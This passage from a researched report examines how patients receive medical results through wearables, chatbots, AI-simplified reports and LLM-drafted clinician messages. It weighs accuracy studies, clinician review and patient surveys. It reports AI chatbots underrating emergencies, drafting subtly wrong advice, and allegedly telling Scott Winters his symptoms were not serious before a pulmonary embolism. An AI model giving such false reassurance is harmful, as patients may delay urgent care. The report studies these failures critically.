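Other wearers seek care they turn out not to need. In 2020 Wyatt and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic reviewed 264 patients who had come in about an abnormal pulse reading from an Apple Watch, and 30 (11 percent) got a diagnosis that called for action. Only 41 of the records mentioned an alert, so many of the other patients may have been worried by numbers they had looked up themselves. In 2024 Rosman and colleagues surveyed 172 patients with known atrial fibrillation, about half of whom used a wearable. Around a fifth of the users reported intense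 fear or anxiety after irregular rhythm notifications. Wearable users were also more preoccupied with their symptoms than other patients, but anxious patients may be more likely to buy a wearable.

Apple added alerts for possible high blood pressure to its watch in September 2025. The watch has no cuff, so its software looks for patterns in the optical signal over 30 days. If they suggest high blood pressure, it advises the wearer to take readings with an ordinary cuff for a week and show them to a doctor. In Apple's validation study, the sensitivity was about 41 percent and the specificity about 92 percent. If 1,000 people wore the watch and 200 of them had high blood pressure without knowing it, about 82 would get a correct alert and 62 a false one. The other 118 people with high blood pressure would get no alert.

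A false alert leads to a week of readings at home, which is a minor burden. The 118 people whose high blood pressure the watch misses are a bigger worry, because some of them will take the lack of an alert as a sign that their blood pressure is fine. Few people would consider high blood pressure terrible news, so these alerts are only weak evidence of how a wearer would react to something worse.

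### Genetic risk by telephone, website and chatbot

Genetic results are a harder test of direct delivery because patients can do nothing about some of them. One version of the APOE gene, called ε4, raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease without making it certain. *A randomized controlled trial of disclosing genetic risk information* (Christensen, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2017) reports a study that randomly assigned healthy adults to learn their APOE result in person or by telephone. A person delivered the result either way, so the trial did not test delivery by a machine. Among the 257 people in the analysis, those told by telephone got their result about a week sooner, and a year later their anxiety, depression and distress about the test were no worse than in the other group. The comparison was inconclusive for people who had ε4, though their average scores stayed well below the level that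 would concern a clinician.

In a newer American trial, eSMARTER, volunteers were assigned to learn their APOE result from a clinician by video or from an online platform. *Randomized study of methods for returning APOE and pTau-217 results*, by Erickson, Langlois and colleagues, reports that there were 681 volunteers, most in their sixties or early seventies. Two thirds of the volunteers carried at least one copy of ε4, so many of the APOE results were bad news. They could then choose to learn the result of a blood test for pTau-217, a protein linked to Alzheimer's. Those assigned to the platform could use a website or a chatbot, switch between the two, or book a video appointment with a clinician, according to Veeva's registry entry, *Evaluation of Self-Mediated Alternatives for Risk Testing Education and Return of Results*.

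Given the choice, 375 people used the website for their gene result and 64 used the chatbot. Among those who went on to get the blood result online, 14 of the 39 who had started with the chatbot stayed with it, compared with 273 of the 308 who had started with the website. Perhaps people facing a frightening result would rather read at their own pace than talk with software. Erickson and colleagues finished collecting data in November 2025. Their first reports cover recruitment and choices, and they have yet to report the comparison of anxiety, distress and knowledge. Three quarters of the volunteers had a university degree and 90 percent were white, which will limit how widely any reassuring result applies.

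### Which results the chatbot gave

BRIDGE, a trial at the University of Utah and NYU Langone Health in New York, tested a chatbot on a larger scale. Software searched medical records for adults who had never had cancer but whose family history qualified them for a genetic test of cancer risk. *Uptake of Cancer Genetic Services for Chatbot vs Standard-of-Care Delivery Models* (Kaphingst, Kohlmann and colleagues, 2024) reports on 3,073 patients who were invited either to an appointment with a genetic counsellor or to an online chat covering the same material. In the chatbot group, 25.7 percent completed this first step and 12.3 percent went on to complete the test, compared with 23.8 and 13.6 percent in the counsellor group. Both differences met the researchers' standards for equivalence, although the difference in testing at the New York site alone did not. Only eight people in the chatbot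 group asked to see a counsellor.

Those figures concern the conversation before the test, so they aren't evidence about breaking bad news. *Comparing models of delivery for cancer genetics services* (Kaphingst, Kohlmann and colleagues, 2021), the trial's protocol, describes how patients in the chatbot group were to get their results. A genetic counsellor reviewed every result. If the test had found nothing, the patient got a portal message with a link to a second chat, which gave the negative result and explained what it meant for their future care. If the test had found a harmful variant or a variant of uncertain significance, a counsellor told the patient by telephone or video.

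Treating uncertain variants like harmful ones was sensible, given how many of the Pennsylvania patients mistook an uncertain result for a negative one. The chatbot also had little room for error, because staff had written its answers in advance and questions that the software couldn't match to an answer went to the genetics team. A patient who knows how the system works can guess that a call from the counsellor isn't about a negative result, but unlike with a portal, the counsellor is already on the line.

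The 2024 results show how many patients took up counselling and testing, but not how they reacted to what they learned. Most of this research has the same gap. *Metrics Used for the Evaluation of Chatbots Providing Cancer Genetic Risk Assessment*, a 2026 review, found that the chatbot offered education both before and after the test in only one of its 14 studies. The National Cancer Institute describes a phase III trial that also aims to get more young people with cancer to have counselling and testing.

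Another chatbot, AYA-RISE, does discuss bad news with people, though they are patients at a clinic for inherited cancer risk. Kamihara and colleagues developed it for people aged 12 to 24 with one of nine inherited syndromes, with help from some of the patients and their families. It tells them how likely they are to get cancer. In a pilot study, 20 percent could correctly state their lifetime risk before the clinic visit and 90 percent could afterwards, while average distress rose only slightly, from 3.4 to 3.6. Every percentage in the pilot is a multiple of ten, which suggests that very few people took part. The patients had also seen a clinician, who may have been responsible for most of the improvement.

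The randomised trial that followed, with 115 participants, keeps the clinician too. One group has the standard genetic counselling visit, and the other gets the chatbot as well. This design can show whether a chatbot adds something to a counsellor but not whether it could replace one. As with BRIDGE, people wrote the chatbot's text, as another registry entry, BiotechHunter's *Intervention For AYAS With Cancer Risk Syndromes*, explains to prospective participants. We can learn little from either trial about an LLM that composes its own replies.

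### Where direct delivery has worked

The eye test is the clearest success, but it differs from an unexpected flag on a CT scan in ways that probably matter. The patients had agreed to be tested for a particular disease, whereas Qiu Sijun went to hospital for a diabetes check and got a call about his pancreas. The question was also narrow enough for three possible results to cover it, each with an obvious next step. Treatment could save the patient's sight, and clinic staff could start arranging it.

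The watch alerts share the first three of these features, but no one makes sure that the wearer gets to a doctor, and most of the Apple participants were lost at that step. BRIDGE also suggests that a ready next step matters, since the results left to counsellors were the ones that needed a decision about what to do next. This feature has the best evidence of the four, because attendance doubled when Pedersen and colleagues changed that part of the visit, though they also changed its speed. No trial has varied the other three. Prior consent and a narrow question were present wherever direct delivery went well, but in those cases the researchers had also chosen an easy place to start.

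The eSMARTER study should soon provide a proper test of whether a condition needs to be treatable for a machine to give the patient the result directly. Its volunteers cannot remove an ε4 gene. If the carriers who learned of it from a website turn out no more distressed than those who spoke to a clinician, treatability may matter less than it seems, at least for people who volunteered to find out and could book a clinician when they wanted one.

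## Does a clinician's review make AI-written explanations safe?

The chatbot in the Utah and New York trial could use only answers that staff had written in advance. An LLM writes a new explanation for each patient, so nobody can approve the wording before the result exists. Instead, a clinician can review each draft before it goes out. The safety of this arrangement depends on how often the drafts are wrong and how often the clinician notices.

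### How a draft gets made

When a result enters the medical record, the software sends it to an LLM with a set of instructions and selected details from the patient's chart. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, describe a closely related tool at a Dutch academic hospital that drafts replies to patients' messages. The software sorted each message into one of four categories, such as results or medications, each with its own instructions. The LLM also received facts such as the patient's age, allergies, medicines and future appointments. The clinician then saw the message and the draft together and chose whether to start from the draft or a blank page. The software did not allow anyone to send a draft straight to the patient.

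A model can base its draft only on the chart data it can see. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* assessed drafted replies in primary care, where the model could see a patient's medicines but not the notes from clinic visits. Of 139 drafts on general matters, 40 percent had weaknesses in how they delivered information, often because it did not match what the patient needed to know. The drafts also had slightly more weaknesses than strengths in how they responded to emotion, the step of SPIKES that doctors expected to find hardest.

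### Stanford's pilot and Epic's tool

Stanford Health Care built a tool that uses Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to draft comments on laboratory, imaging and pathology results. Between January and March 2025, 244 primary care clinicians used it at least once, and 93 of them answered a survey reported in *Clinician Perspectives on AI-Generated Drafts of Patient Test Result Explanations* (Shah, Nair and colleagues, 2025). Among respondents, 85 percent found the tool easy to use and 72 percent thought it produced better explanations. They estimated that it saved a median of 1.1 minutes per result, though individual estimates ranged from five minutes saved to more than three lost. The tool also motivated 42 percent to send comments more often, which could matter a good deal to patients who would otherwise get a report without an explanation.

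Accuracy drew the most complaints, and 13 of the 16 written remarks about it were negative. One clinician said the tool skipped some laboratory values and explained others wrongly. Another used it less because patients wrote back with more questions. Only 54 percent of respondents thought it was ready for wide use. Clinicians who liked the tool may have been more likely to respond, and Shah and colleagues did not count errors or survey patients. The pilot provides the least evidence on pathology, where many cancer diagnoses first appear. Only two remarks concerned pathology, both neutral, and one came from a clinician with too little experience to judge.

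Epic now offers a similar function, called Art, inside its record software. More than 85 percent of its customers use some form of its AI, according to Epic's *Real results right now*, but that figure covers every AI tool it sells. Memorial Hermann (2026), a health system in Houston, began piloting AI drafts of result comments in December 2025 and had used them for more than 55,000 messages by September. Patients sent 32 percent fewer follow-up messages about their results when the clinician had started from a draft. But clinicians chose when to use a draft, and may have written their own comments on the complicated results that prompt the most questions. Drafts saved clinicians an average of nine seconds per comment, far less than the Stanford clinicians' estimate. A small saving is not a bad sign for safety, because checking a draft takes time.

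### What simplified reports get wrong

The best trial of simplified reports in patients with serious illness, *A Prospective Controlled Trial of Large Language Model-based Simplification* (2025), enrolled 200 adults with cancer in Munich who were having routine CT scans to track their disease. Researchers assigned patients alternately to receive the standard report or a version that Meta's Llama 3.3 had rewritten and a radiologist had checked. The simplified reports had the reading level of a 14-year-old, compared with that of a university student for the standard reports. Patients who received the simplified version read it in a median of two minutes, compared with seven for the standard report, and found it much easier to understand and more useful.

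Before correction, 6 percent of the AI texts contained factual errors, 7 percent left something out and 3 percent added something inappropriate. The radiologists judged 4 percent of the texts to have severe factual errors and 4 percent to have severe omissions. The ASCO Post's *AI Simplifies Patients' Comprehension of CT Reports* (2025) quotes the lead author, Philipp Prucker, calling language models "no substitute for medical staff".

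Other studies found about as many errors but fewer serious ones. Alabed, Anderson and colleagues (2026) pooled 38 studies in *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* and put the overall error rate at 7.2 percent. Clinically significant errors occurred in 0.9 percent of texts, but that figure comes from only two studies. The Munich study may have found more serious errors because cancer reports are harder to simplify or because its radiologists were stricter. Its rate is also uncertain because it is based on only four texts in a hundred.

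Most of those 38 studies used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are now old. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but *AI tools to simplify medical reports for patients* (Healthcare in Europe, 2026) describes a Madrid team that tested several models and still found oversimplified, incoherent and invented content.

Some failures are errors of emphasis, which are harder to catch. In a Colorado pilot, ChatGPT summarised 30 scans of the brain, spine and neck, and specialists judged that about 85 percent of the summaries captured the original well. UCHealth's *Can AI translations of medical test results reduce confusion and anxiety* (2025) gives examples of the rest. One summary called the vertebral artery, which supplies the brain, "a smaller artery in your neck". Others overemphasised minor findings such as mild sinus disease and recommended unnecessary follow-up.

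Justin Honce, the neuroradiologist who ran the pilot, also pointed out that a growing cancer and damage from treatment can look very similar on a scan. A clinician's review is therefore more useful when the clinician knows the patient. A radiologist might approve a summary that an oncologist, who knows what treatment the patient has had, would want to change.

### Feeling informed and being informed

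Most of these studies asked readers whether they understood, and people are poor judges of that. A summary may seem clear to them even if it leaves out the alarming finding. The Munich patients rated their own comprehension, as did the four volunteers in the Colorado pilot. *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT* reports that the volunteers felt confident they understood the original in 26 percent of their ratings and the summary in 98 percent. Yet Honce told UCHealth that some patients, a small but significant group, understood the reports less well after reading the summaries.

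The largest of these studies, from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), has the same weakness. RSNA's *Using AI Could Help Patients Understand Radiology Reports* describes how 1,815 online volunteers imagined themselves as patients and read three real lung-screening reports (one clear, one mixed and one highly suspicious for cancer), along with ChatGPT's simplified versions, which a radiologist had checked. The volunteers said they understood the AI versions better and felt less anxious, and they were more willing to wait for a scheduled appointment instead of phoning the doctor the same day. But everyone read the original first and the AI version second. People tend to understand a report better the second time, and the shock has partly worn off by then, so the study probably overstates the benefit.

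Two studies that tested readers with questions found smaller or less even gains. *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification* compared original and ChatGPT versions of five kinds of document. Readers did much better with the ChatGPT versions of scan reports, but the gain for pathology reports was about half as large and not statistically significant. In *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 803 online volunteers to read either a brain scan report or ChatGPT's plain version of it. The plain version raised scores by less than a fifth of a question on a seven-question quiz.

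| Study | What it measured | Original | Simplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT* | Ratings expressing confidence in understanding | 26% | 98% |
| Alabed and colleagues | Self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 2.16 | 4.04 |
| *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification* | Questions answered correctly | 62% | 82% |
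| Alarifi and colleagues | Quiz score, out of 7 | 5.61 | 5.78 |

More than 80 percent of Alarifi's volunteers had a degree, and they scored so well on the original report that there was little room to improve. Patients with less education may gain more. Anxiety was the same in both groups, and people who understood more were slightly more anxious. That makes sense if the report contains bad news, since some fear is then justified.

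Pathology reports seem hard to simplify, including the prostate biopsy reports from which men often learn they have cancer. In *Evaluation of prostate cancer pathology reports generated by ChatGPT*, surgeons graded 77 percent of ChatGPT's rewritten biopsy reports as patient-friendly, compared with 95 percent of its rewritten reports on surgically removed prostates. One measure of readability improved, but the school grade needed to read the biopsy reports stayed about the same.

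An ongoing Wisconsin study should show how real cancer patients respond. *Implementing AI-Assisted, Patient-Friendly Imaging Report Summaries to Enhance Oncology Care Delivery*, a University of Wisconsin registry entry, describes a plan to give patients summaries with their imaging results and survey up to 2,000 of them about comprehension, anxiety and the clinic's communication. Three groups of cancer doctors will start using the tool two months apart. Patients whose scans show that the cancer has grown can answer the surveys, but the researchers will not interview them, so the detailed accounts will come from people with better news.

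### Do clinicians catch the errors?

Clinicians reject or rewrite many AI drafts. Most of the evidence comes from drafted replies to patients' messages, which have been in use longer than drafted result comments. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI*, found that clinicians in live pilots used between 12 and 36 percent of drafts. At one site they sent 2.6 percent with little or no editing. In the Dutch hospital, doctors started from the draft for 58 percent of replies, but more than half of those replies kept a tenth or less of its wording. Oncologists started from the draft in 15 of 70 replies, perhaps because every specialty had to use the same generic instructions.

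A draft that reads well but leaves something out is more dangerous than a bad one, which is easy to reject. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) gives an example from a study of 146,000 portal conversations. A 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The AI suggested telling her that the medication might require changes to her diet. Her doctor instead asked whether she could be pregnant. The AI's advice was plausible enough that a hurried doctor could have sent it.

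Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, looked for this pattern in 1,570 drafts at Stanford, using another LLM to grade them. The drafts clinicians used averaged 0.27 errors, compared with 0.69 for those they discarded, so clinicians were picking the better ones. Mistakes such as the wrong patient's name were rarer in the used drafts, but a few subtler faults were slightly more common, including failure to send the patient for urgent care or explain which symptoms should prompt a call. This evidence is thin because clinicians had used only 132 of the drafts, the differences were about one percentage point or less, and the grading LLM matched a physician's error labels for only half of the messages. It also graded the drafts rather than the messages sent, so clinicians may have fixed some of the faults before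 sending.

A 2023 experiment in Boston suggests how an AI draft can change what a doctor tells a patient. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, had six radiation oncologists answer questions from invented cancer patients, first unaided and then by editing a draft from GPT-4. Unaided replies averaged 34 words and edited drafts 160, almost as long as the original drafts. The edited replies were also closer in content to the drafts than to the unaided replies. The drafts contained more education and self-care advice than the unaided replies but were less likely to include advice to come in. The doctors judged that 7.1 percent of the drafts they rated could cause severe harm if sent unedited, and one could cause death, mostly because the draft was wrong about how urgent the problem was.

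The doctors agreed with one another much more when they had a draft to edit. GPT-4's draft may have reminded them of things they would all have endorsed, or they may have adopted its judgement. In a serious case, a shared error is worse than a disagreement because a second doctor is less likely to notice it.

Interviews with eye surgeons in India suggest that clinicians may approve AI-written advice that differs from their own. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) asked nine surgeons to answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. When they could edit the AI's drafts directly, they changed 34 and left 110 as they were. One surgeon tells patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but kept a draft that said one week because it was "not completely wrong". Another said that the AI's answers "can manipulate our thinking". The surgeons did catch clear mistakes,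 such as a draft claiming that cataract surgery involves no needle in the eye.

The same study contains the best argument for drafts. Other surgeons, who did not know how each answer was written, rated the edited drafts as more accurate and complete than the answers surgeons wrote from scratch. They rated few answers as harmful, 14 of the unaided ones and 7 of the edited ones. A reviewed draft can contain errors and still be better than what a busy doctor would have typed. That comparison may not apply to a suspicious scan, where there is no standard answer and the doctor has information about the patient that the LLM lacks.

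If 4 percent of AI explanations contain a severe error, as in Munich, and reviewers catch nine in ten of those errors, 40 of every 10,000 patients would still receive an explanation with a severe error. The nine-in-ten figure is a guess, used here to illustrate how review can reduce the danger without removing it.

Reviewers will find it hard to stay careful while also saving time. Xi (2026), in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, summarises a study in which doctors took longest to edit messages about clinical interpretation. Serious results need that kind of editing. Tim Burdick, a family doctor who worked on the Dartmouth study, guesses that doctors must change less than 30 percent of a draft for the tool to help much. As drafts improve, a reviewer who has approved fifty good ones in a row has less reason to read the next one closely. The number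 of drafts also makes careful review harder. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that a New York health system's software drafted replies to every message, including the 80 percent that nobody answered, which gave staff more to review.

### The explanation that arrives second

Even a perfect review can come after the patient has read the result. Most patients with portal access look at their results before they hear from a clinician. Shah and colleagues present their tool partly as a response to the anxiety that immediate release causes. But Epic's version writes its draft when the clinician opens the result, which may be hours or days after the patient did.

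For those patients, the draft corrects or confirms what they already believe. This is still useful, as the prompt calls from counsellors in Pennsylvania showed, but it cannot spare them an evening alone with the words "suspicious for malignancy". The clinician also has to write for a patient who may have searched the internet that evening, and neither the clinician nor the LLM knows what she found.

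A hospital could have the summary written before the report goes out, so that the radiologist checks and signs both. Patients would then get the plain and technical versions together, which is close to what the Pennsylvania patients liked best. However, Honce told UCHealth that the checking is "very time-consuming" and did not expect hospitals to use such summaries for complex reports soon. A hospital could also post the AI summary immediately without a check, but this would put patients in much the same position as if they had pasted the report into a chatbot. Or it could hold the report until the summary is ready, at least for patients who chose this when they had the test. For a grave result, a phone call may well be quicker than any of these.

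### Telling patients that AI wrote the draft

Patients tend to like the AI's writing but dislike learning that AI wrote it. For *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (2025), Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system in late 2023. Each person read replies to three invented messages, about a prescription refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. A doctor wrote some of the replies, and GPT-3.5 wrote the others, which physicians lightly edited. The researchers varied the authorship labels separately, so some labels were false.

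The AI replies satisfied 85 percent of readers, compared with 76 percent for doctors' replies, and left readers feeling better cared for. Labelling a reply as AI-written rather than doctor-written lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points on a five-point scale. Unlabelled replies did about as well as those labelled as a doctor's, which suggests that readers assume a human wrote the message unless told otherwise.

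The researchers were surprised that the penalty was no larger for the possible cancer than for the refill. But reading about an invented patient's scan is a weak test of this, and the respondents were mostly well educated and had volunteered to advise the hospital. More recently, patients' views seem to depend on the task. *Patients want a human in the loop for AI healthcare tools* (Heath, 2026) describes a survey in which patients accepted AI more readily for administrative work than for diagnosis. Explaining a scan falls somewhere between the two.

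Cavalier and colleagues argue that hospitals should tell patients when software drafted a message, whatever the law requires, because the source of medical information is relevant to the person receiving it. Disclosure lowers satisfaction slightly, and a patient who knows that software drafted the message has a reason to question a sentence that seems odd.

The wording of the notice matters too. A third of respondents ranked this version first out of five: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." That fairly describes a reply that a Dutch doctor rewrote almost completely, but it is misleading for the 110 cataract answers that the surgeons left untouched. An honest notice for those answers would name the software as the author and the doctor as the reviewer.

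## What happens when patients ask a chatbot what a result means?

Patients who open a report at home can paste the text into a chatbot and get an explanation in seconds, without waiting for the clinic. KFF (2026), an American health research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in late February and early March and found that 32 percent had asked an AI tool about their health in the past year. Of those users, 41 percent, or 13 percent of all adults, had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctor's notes. Nineteen percent of all adults had used AI to explain a test, a laboratory result or a diagnosis. Some of them presumably typed in a word or a number without uploading the report.

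In one poll, 28 percent of people who had used AI for health questions said a major reason was that a result had arrived before they could discuss it with a clinician. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, describes a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults in late 2025, in which 25 percent had used AI for health. Of those who had done so in the previous 30 days, 44 percent had asked it to interpret medical information. Neither poll separated biopsy reports from cholesterol tests, so they don't show how many people learn of a serious finding this way.

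### What the chatbot has to work from

Chatbots inside a portal can read the patient's record, while general ones, such as ChatGPT, have only what the patient types, pastes or connects.

Portal chatbots are newer, and researchers have published little about them. *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal* (Tai-Seale, Millen and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at UC San Diego in which 131 patients used an early version of Epic's assistant in a test copy of the portal. The patients opened any of their own results and typed questions about them. The developers had instructed the model, GPT-4.1, to answer only from the test results, never to invent any, and to write at the reading level of an 11-year-old. Patients found it easy to use, and 77 percent said they were very or extremely likely to use it again. But nobody logged the replies or checked them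 systematically for errors, so the trial provides very little evidence about the chatbot's accuracy.

One patient in the trial had a pathology report that listed several colon polyps, and asked how worried to be. Tai-Seale and colleagues thought this patient needed help knowing what to ask. The tissue of one polyp was benign, but its size still called for further monitoring. A patient who doesn't know that size matters can't ask about it, whereas a doctor following SPIKES would bring it up when agreeing on a plan.

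Two chatbots in American patient portals reached patients in 2026. TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients* describes the conversational version of Epic's assistant, and Oracle (2026) announced a competing chatbot in August. In July, OpenAI began letting American users connect their medical records to ChatGPT (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026).

| Chatbot | What it can draw on | What it refuses | How it passes the patient to a person |
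|---|---|---|---|
| Ask Emmie | Past visits and the last 12 months of test results | Epic names no topics | Can put the patient in the queue for a virtual visit |
| Oracle's portal | The patient's Oracle record | Diagnoses, medical advice and treatment recommendations | Suggests the patient's own clinician or, in an emergency, 911; can book appointments |
| ChatGPT with a pasted report | The pasted text, and memories of earlier chats | OpenAI names no topics, but says ChatGPT does not replace medical professionals | Can advise the patient to seek care |
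| ChatGPT with connected records | The above, plus records from supported hospitals and Apple Health data | The same | The same |

None of the companies' announcements mentions a separate rule for cancer or genetic results. The Utah and New York trial was more cautious. Its chatbot delivered only negative results and left the others to a genetic counsellor. Oracle's ban on diagnosis offers less protection than it seems to, because a biopsy report already contains the diagnosis, and a chatbot can tell a patient she has cancer just by putting "invasive carcinoma" into plain words.

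Access to the record should help the chatbot, since a pasted report may not mention a treatment that could explain a new shadow. But the record can also have gaps. The 12-month figure comes from Epic's account of Reid Health, a rural health system in Indiana and Ohio. If it is a strict limit, the chatbot could miss an older scan showing that a nodule has not grown for three years. OpenAI warns users that connected information may be incomplete or out of date.

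The commentator Davis Austria points out in *If AI Reads Your Medical Record, It Should Show Its Work* (2026) that ChatGPT can now offer health suggestions without the patient asking a new question. These suggestions can sound complete even when the records behind them are not. If the latest record were a biopsy report, an unprompted message about it would also skip the SPIKES step of asking whether the patient wants to know.

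Clinicians cannot see patients' conversations with Ask Emmie. Trevor Berceau, an Epic director, told TechTarget that the company is weighing the benefits of sharing them against patients' privacy. Some patients value that privacy because they prefer to ask a chatbot about embarrassing symptoms. But a doctor who phones the morning after a result appears won't know what the hospital's own chatbot has told the patient.

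### Twenty patients in Antalya

In July 2026 researchers in Turkey interviewed 20 people who had received a cancer diagnosis in the previous six months and had used a chatbot since. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients* (Alemdar, Çolak and colleagues, 2026) reports that the patients mostly turned to chatbots between seeing a test result and hearing a clinician explain it. A 42-year-old woman did not understand the terms in her first biopsy report, so she uploaded it to a chatbot. She learned from the reply that she had breast cancer, and then made an appointment with her doctor.

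Another woman of the same age was so frightened by a chatbot's answer that she could not go to bed until morning. Her doctor's explanation comforted her, and she no longer asks ChatGPT or Google about illness. A 34-year-old sent ChatGPT screenshots of her reports while she waited for appointments and felt "a preliminary relief", though hearing the news from her doctor was "a completely different feeling". Relief from chatbots was generally temporary, and lasting reassurance came mainly from the doctor.

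A man with stomach cancer thought that the chatbot and the doctor might give the same answer, but that the doctor would prepare him for it first. The knowledge step of SPIKES includes a warning for this purpose. Software could easily give a warning too, and could ask whether the patient wanted to go on. A patient who pastes in a report and asks what it means has arguably already agreed to go on, but she may not have realised that the report could show cancer.

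Some patients hid their chatbot use from their doctors because they feared disapproval. One man who brought information from ChatGPT to his appointment said the doctor threw the paper down in front of him and told him to let ChatGPT examine him. Another patient's doctor said he used such tools himself. Alemdar and colleagues recommend that clinicians ask about chatbots without judgement, which fits into the perception step of SPIKES.

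The patients may have been polite about doctors because the interviewer was an oncologist who treated some of them. The researchers recruited at a cancer clinic, so the study could not include anyone who had stayed away because a chatbot wrongly reassured them. The researchers also did not check whether the chatbots' answers were right.

### Good answers that users don't get

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how much chatbots help people judge a medical problem. They gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked them which conditions might be responsible and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three LLMs, chosen at random, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home, most often an internet search.

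When the researchers gave the LLMs the full scenarios, the models identified a relevant condition 95 percent of the time. People using the same models identified one less than 35 percent of the time, which was worse than people without an LLM, and they were no better at choosing what to do.

In the transcripts, the LLMs mentioned a relevant condition in only about 70 percent of the conversations, partly because users left things out. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. Users then often failed to pick the right condition out of the reply. The LLMs suggested about two conditions per conversation, and only a third of the suggestions were correct.

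These scenarios described symptoms, not test results. A patient who pastes in a whole report is less likely to leave out important details, but still has to interpret the reply. If it lists cancer alongside infection and old scarring, the patient must judge which is likely and whether to phone the clinic that night.

The experiment used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all now old. OpenAI says its newer models are better at asking for missing details, which should help with the first problem. But Bean and colleagues found that simulated participants scored better than the human ones, and that their scores only weakly matched the real results. This matters for Epic because, according to Tai-Seale and colleagues, it now tests its assistant in thousands of simulated conversations. Another AI grades the conversations, and people occasionally audit the grading. This should catch many wrong statements,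 but it may miss how real patients misunderstand correct ones.

### False alarm and false reassurance

A chatbot can make a harmless result sound frightening or a dangerous one sound harmless. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, found both errors in the version of ChatGPT Health that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 case descriptions, varied each in 16 ways, and had the software choose how urgently the patient needed care. When the patient could safely have monitored the condition at home, it recommended seeing a doctor 65 percent of the time. In emergencies, it told the patient 52 percent of the time to see a doctor within a day or two instead of going to the emergency department.

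The second figure, which drew most of the attention, comes from only two emergencies: an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate check on stroke, meningitis and two other textbook emergencies, the software made no such errors in 128 answers.

Half of the descriptions included findings such as laboratory values, which reduced false alarms. For minor illnesses, the share of correct answers rose from 34 to 95 percent with these findings. The software always advised a man with a sore throat to stay at home when the description included a negative strep test. The findings did not help in emergencies, where the error rate was 56 percent with them and 47 percent without, a difference small enough to be chance. In the asthma case, the software correctly identified a raised carbon dioxide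 level as an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, then played it down because he could still speak in full sentences.

One case involved a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner with a crisis helpline appeared in all 16 answers when the description contained only his symptoms, but in none when it also included normal blood tests, although normal blood tests are no reason to worry less about suicide. A cancer patient's report may likewise contain 20 normal values and one alarming line. Ramaswamy and colleagues did not test whether the normal values make a chatbot's explanation of such a report too reassuring, which is worth testing.

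*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) objects that the test worked like an exam. The software had to choose one of four letters and could not ask questions, whereas a real chatbot can hedge or ask how the patient is breathing. This is a fair objection, so the 52 percent figure should not be read as the error rate in ordinary use. But a chatbot that can ask questions may still miss important details, since Bean's participants left some out even though they could answer the LLM's questions.

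Newer models seem to make fewer dangerous errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three of them on questions about lungs and breathing. Each model gave 50 high-risk answers, and the study rated the advice as not urgent enough in 8 percent of them for ChatGPT-5.5, 16 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22 percent for Grok 4.1. Even the lowest rate would be a concern if patients relied on the answer alone.

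In KFF's poll, 42 percent of people who had asked AI about their physical health did not follow up with a doctor. In Gallup's survey, 14 percent of recent users said AI advice had led them to skip a visit in the past 30 days. Many of these people may not have needed to see a doctor, but neither poll distinguishes them from those who did.

### The Winters lawsuit

On 22 July 2026 Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT had given him dangerous reassurance. The case is about symptoms, not a test result. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), Winters had spent months asking ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, about his health. When he described dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure, it advised him to stay in his recliner and not to consider the condition serious until he had at least 8 to 10 more episodes.

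On 13 July 2025 he had a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block arteries in the lungs. Hours earlier, ChatGPT had told him that tenderness in his groin was "not something dangerous". The complaint says the tenderness was an early sign of the embolism and that his doctors thought his immobility had probably caused the clots. He survived, but says he lost his job and his home.

These are allegations, and his lawyers chose which messages to quote. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*, OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never be a substitute for medical care. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o.

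According to the complaint, Winters had uploaded laboratory results and X-rays, and in February 2025 he asked ChatGPT whether his PSA level, a blood marker that can rise with prostate cancer, was consistent with his inflamed prostate. ChatGPT answered that such levels were "not typically expected" with that condition, so it did not falsely reassure him in this exchange. The lawyers object that it then offered him a treatment plan without telling him to see a doctor.

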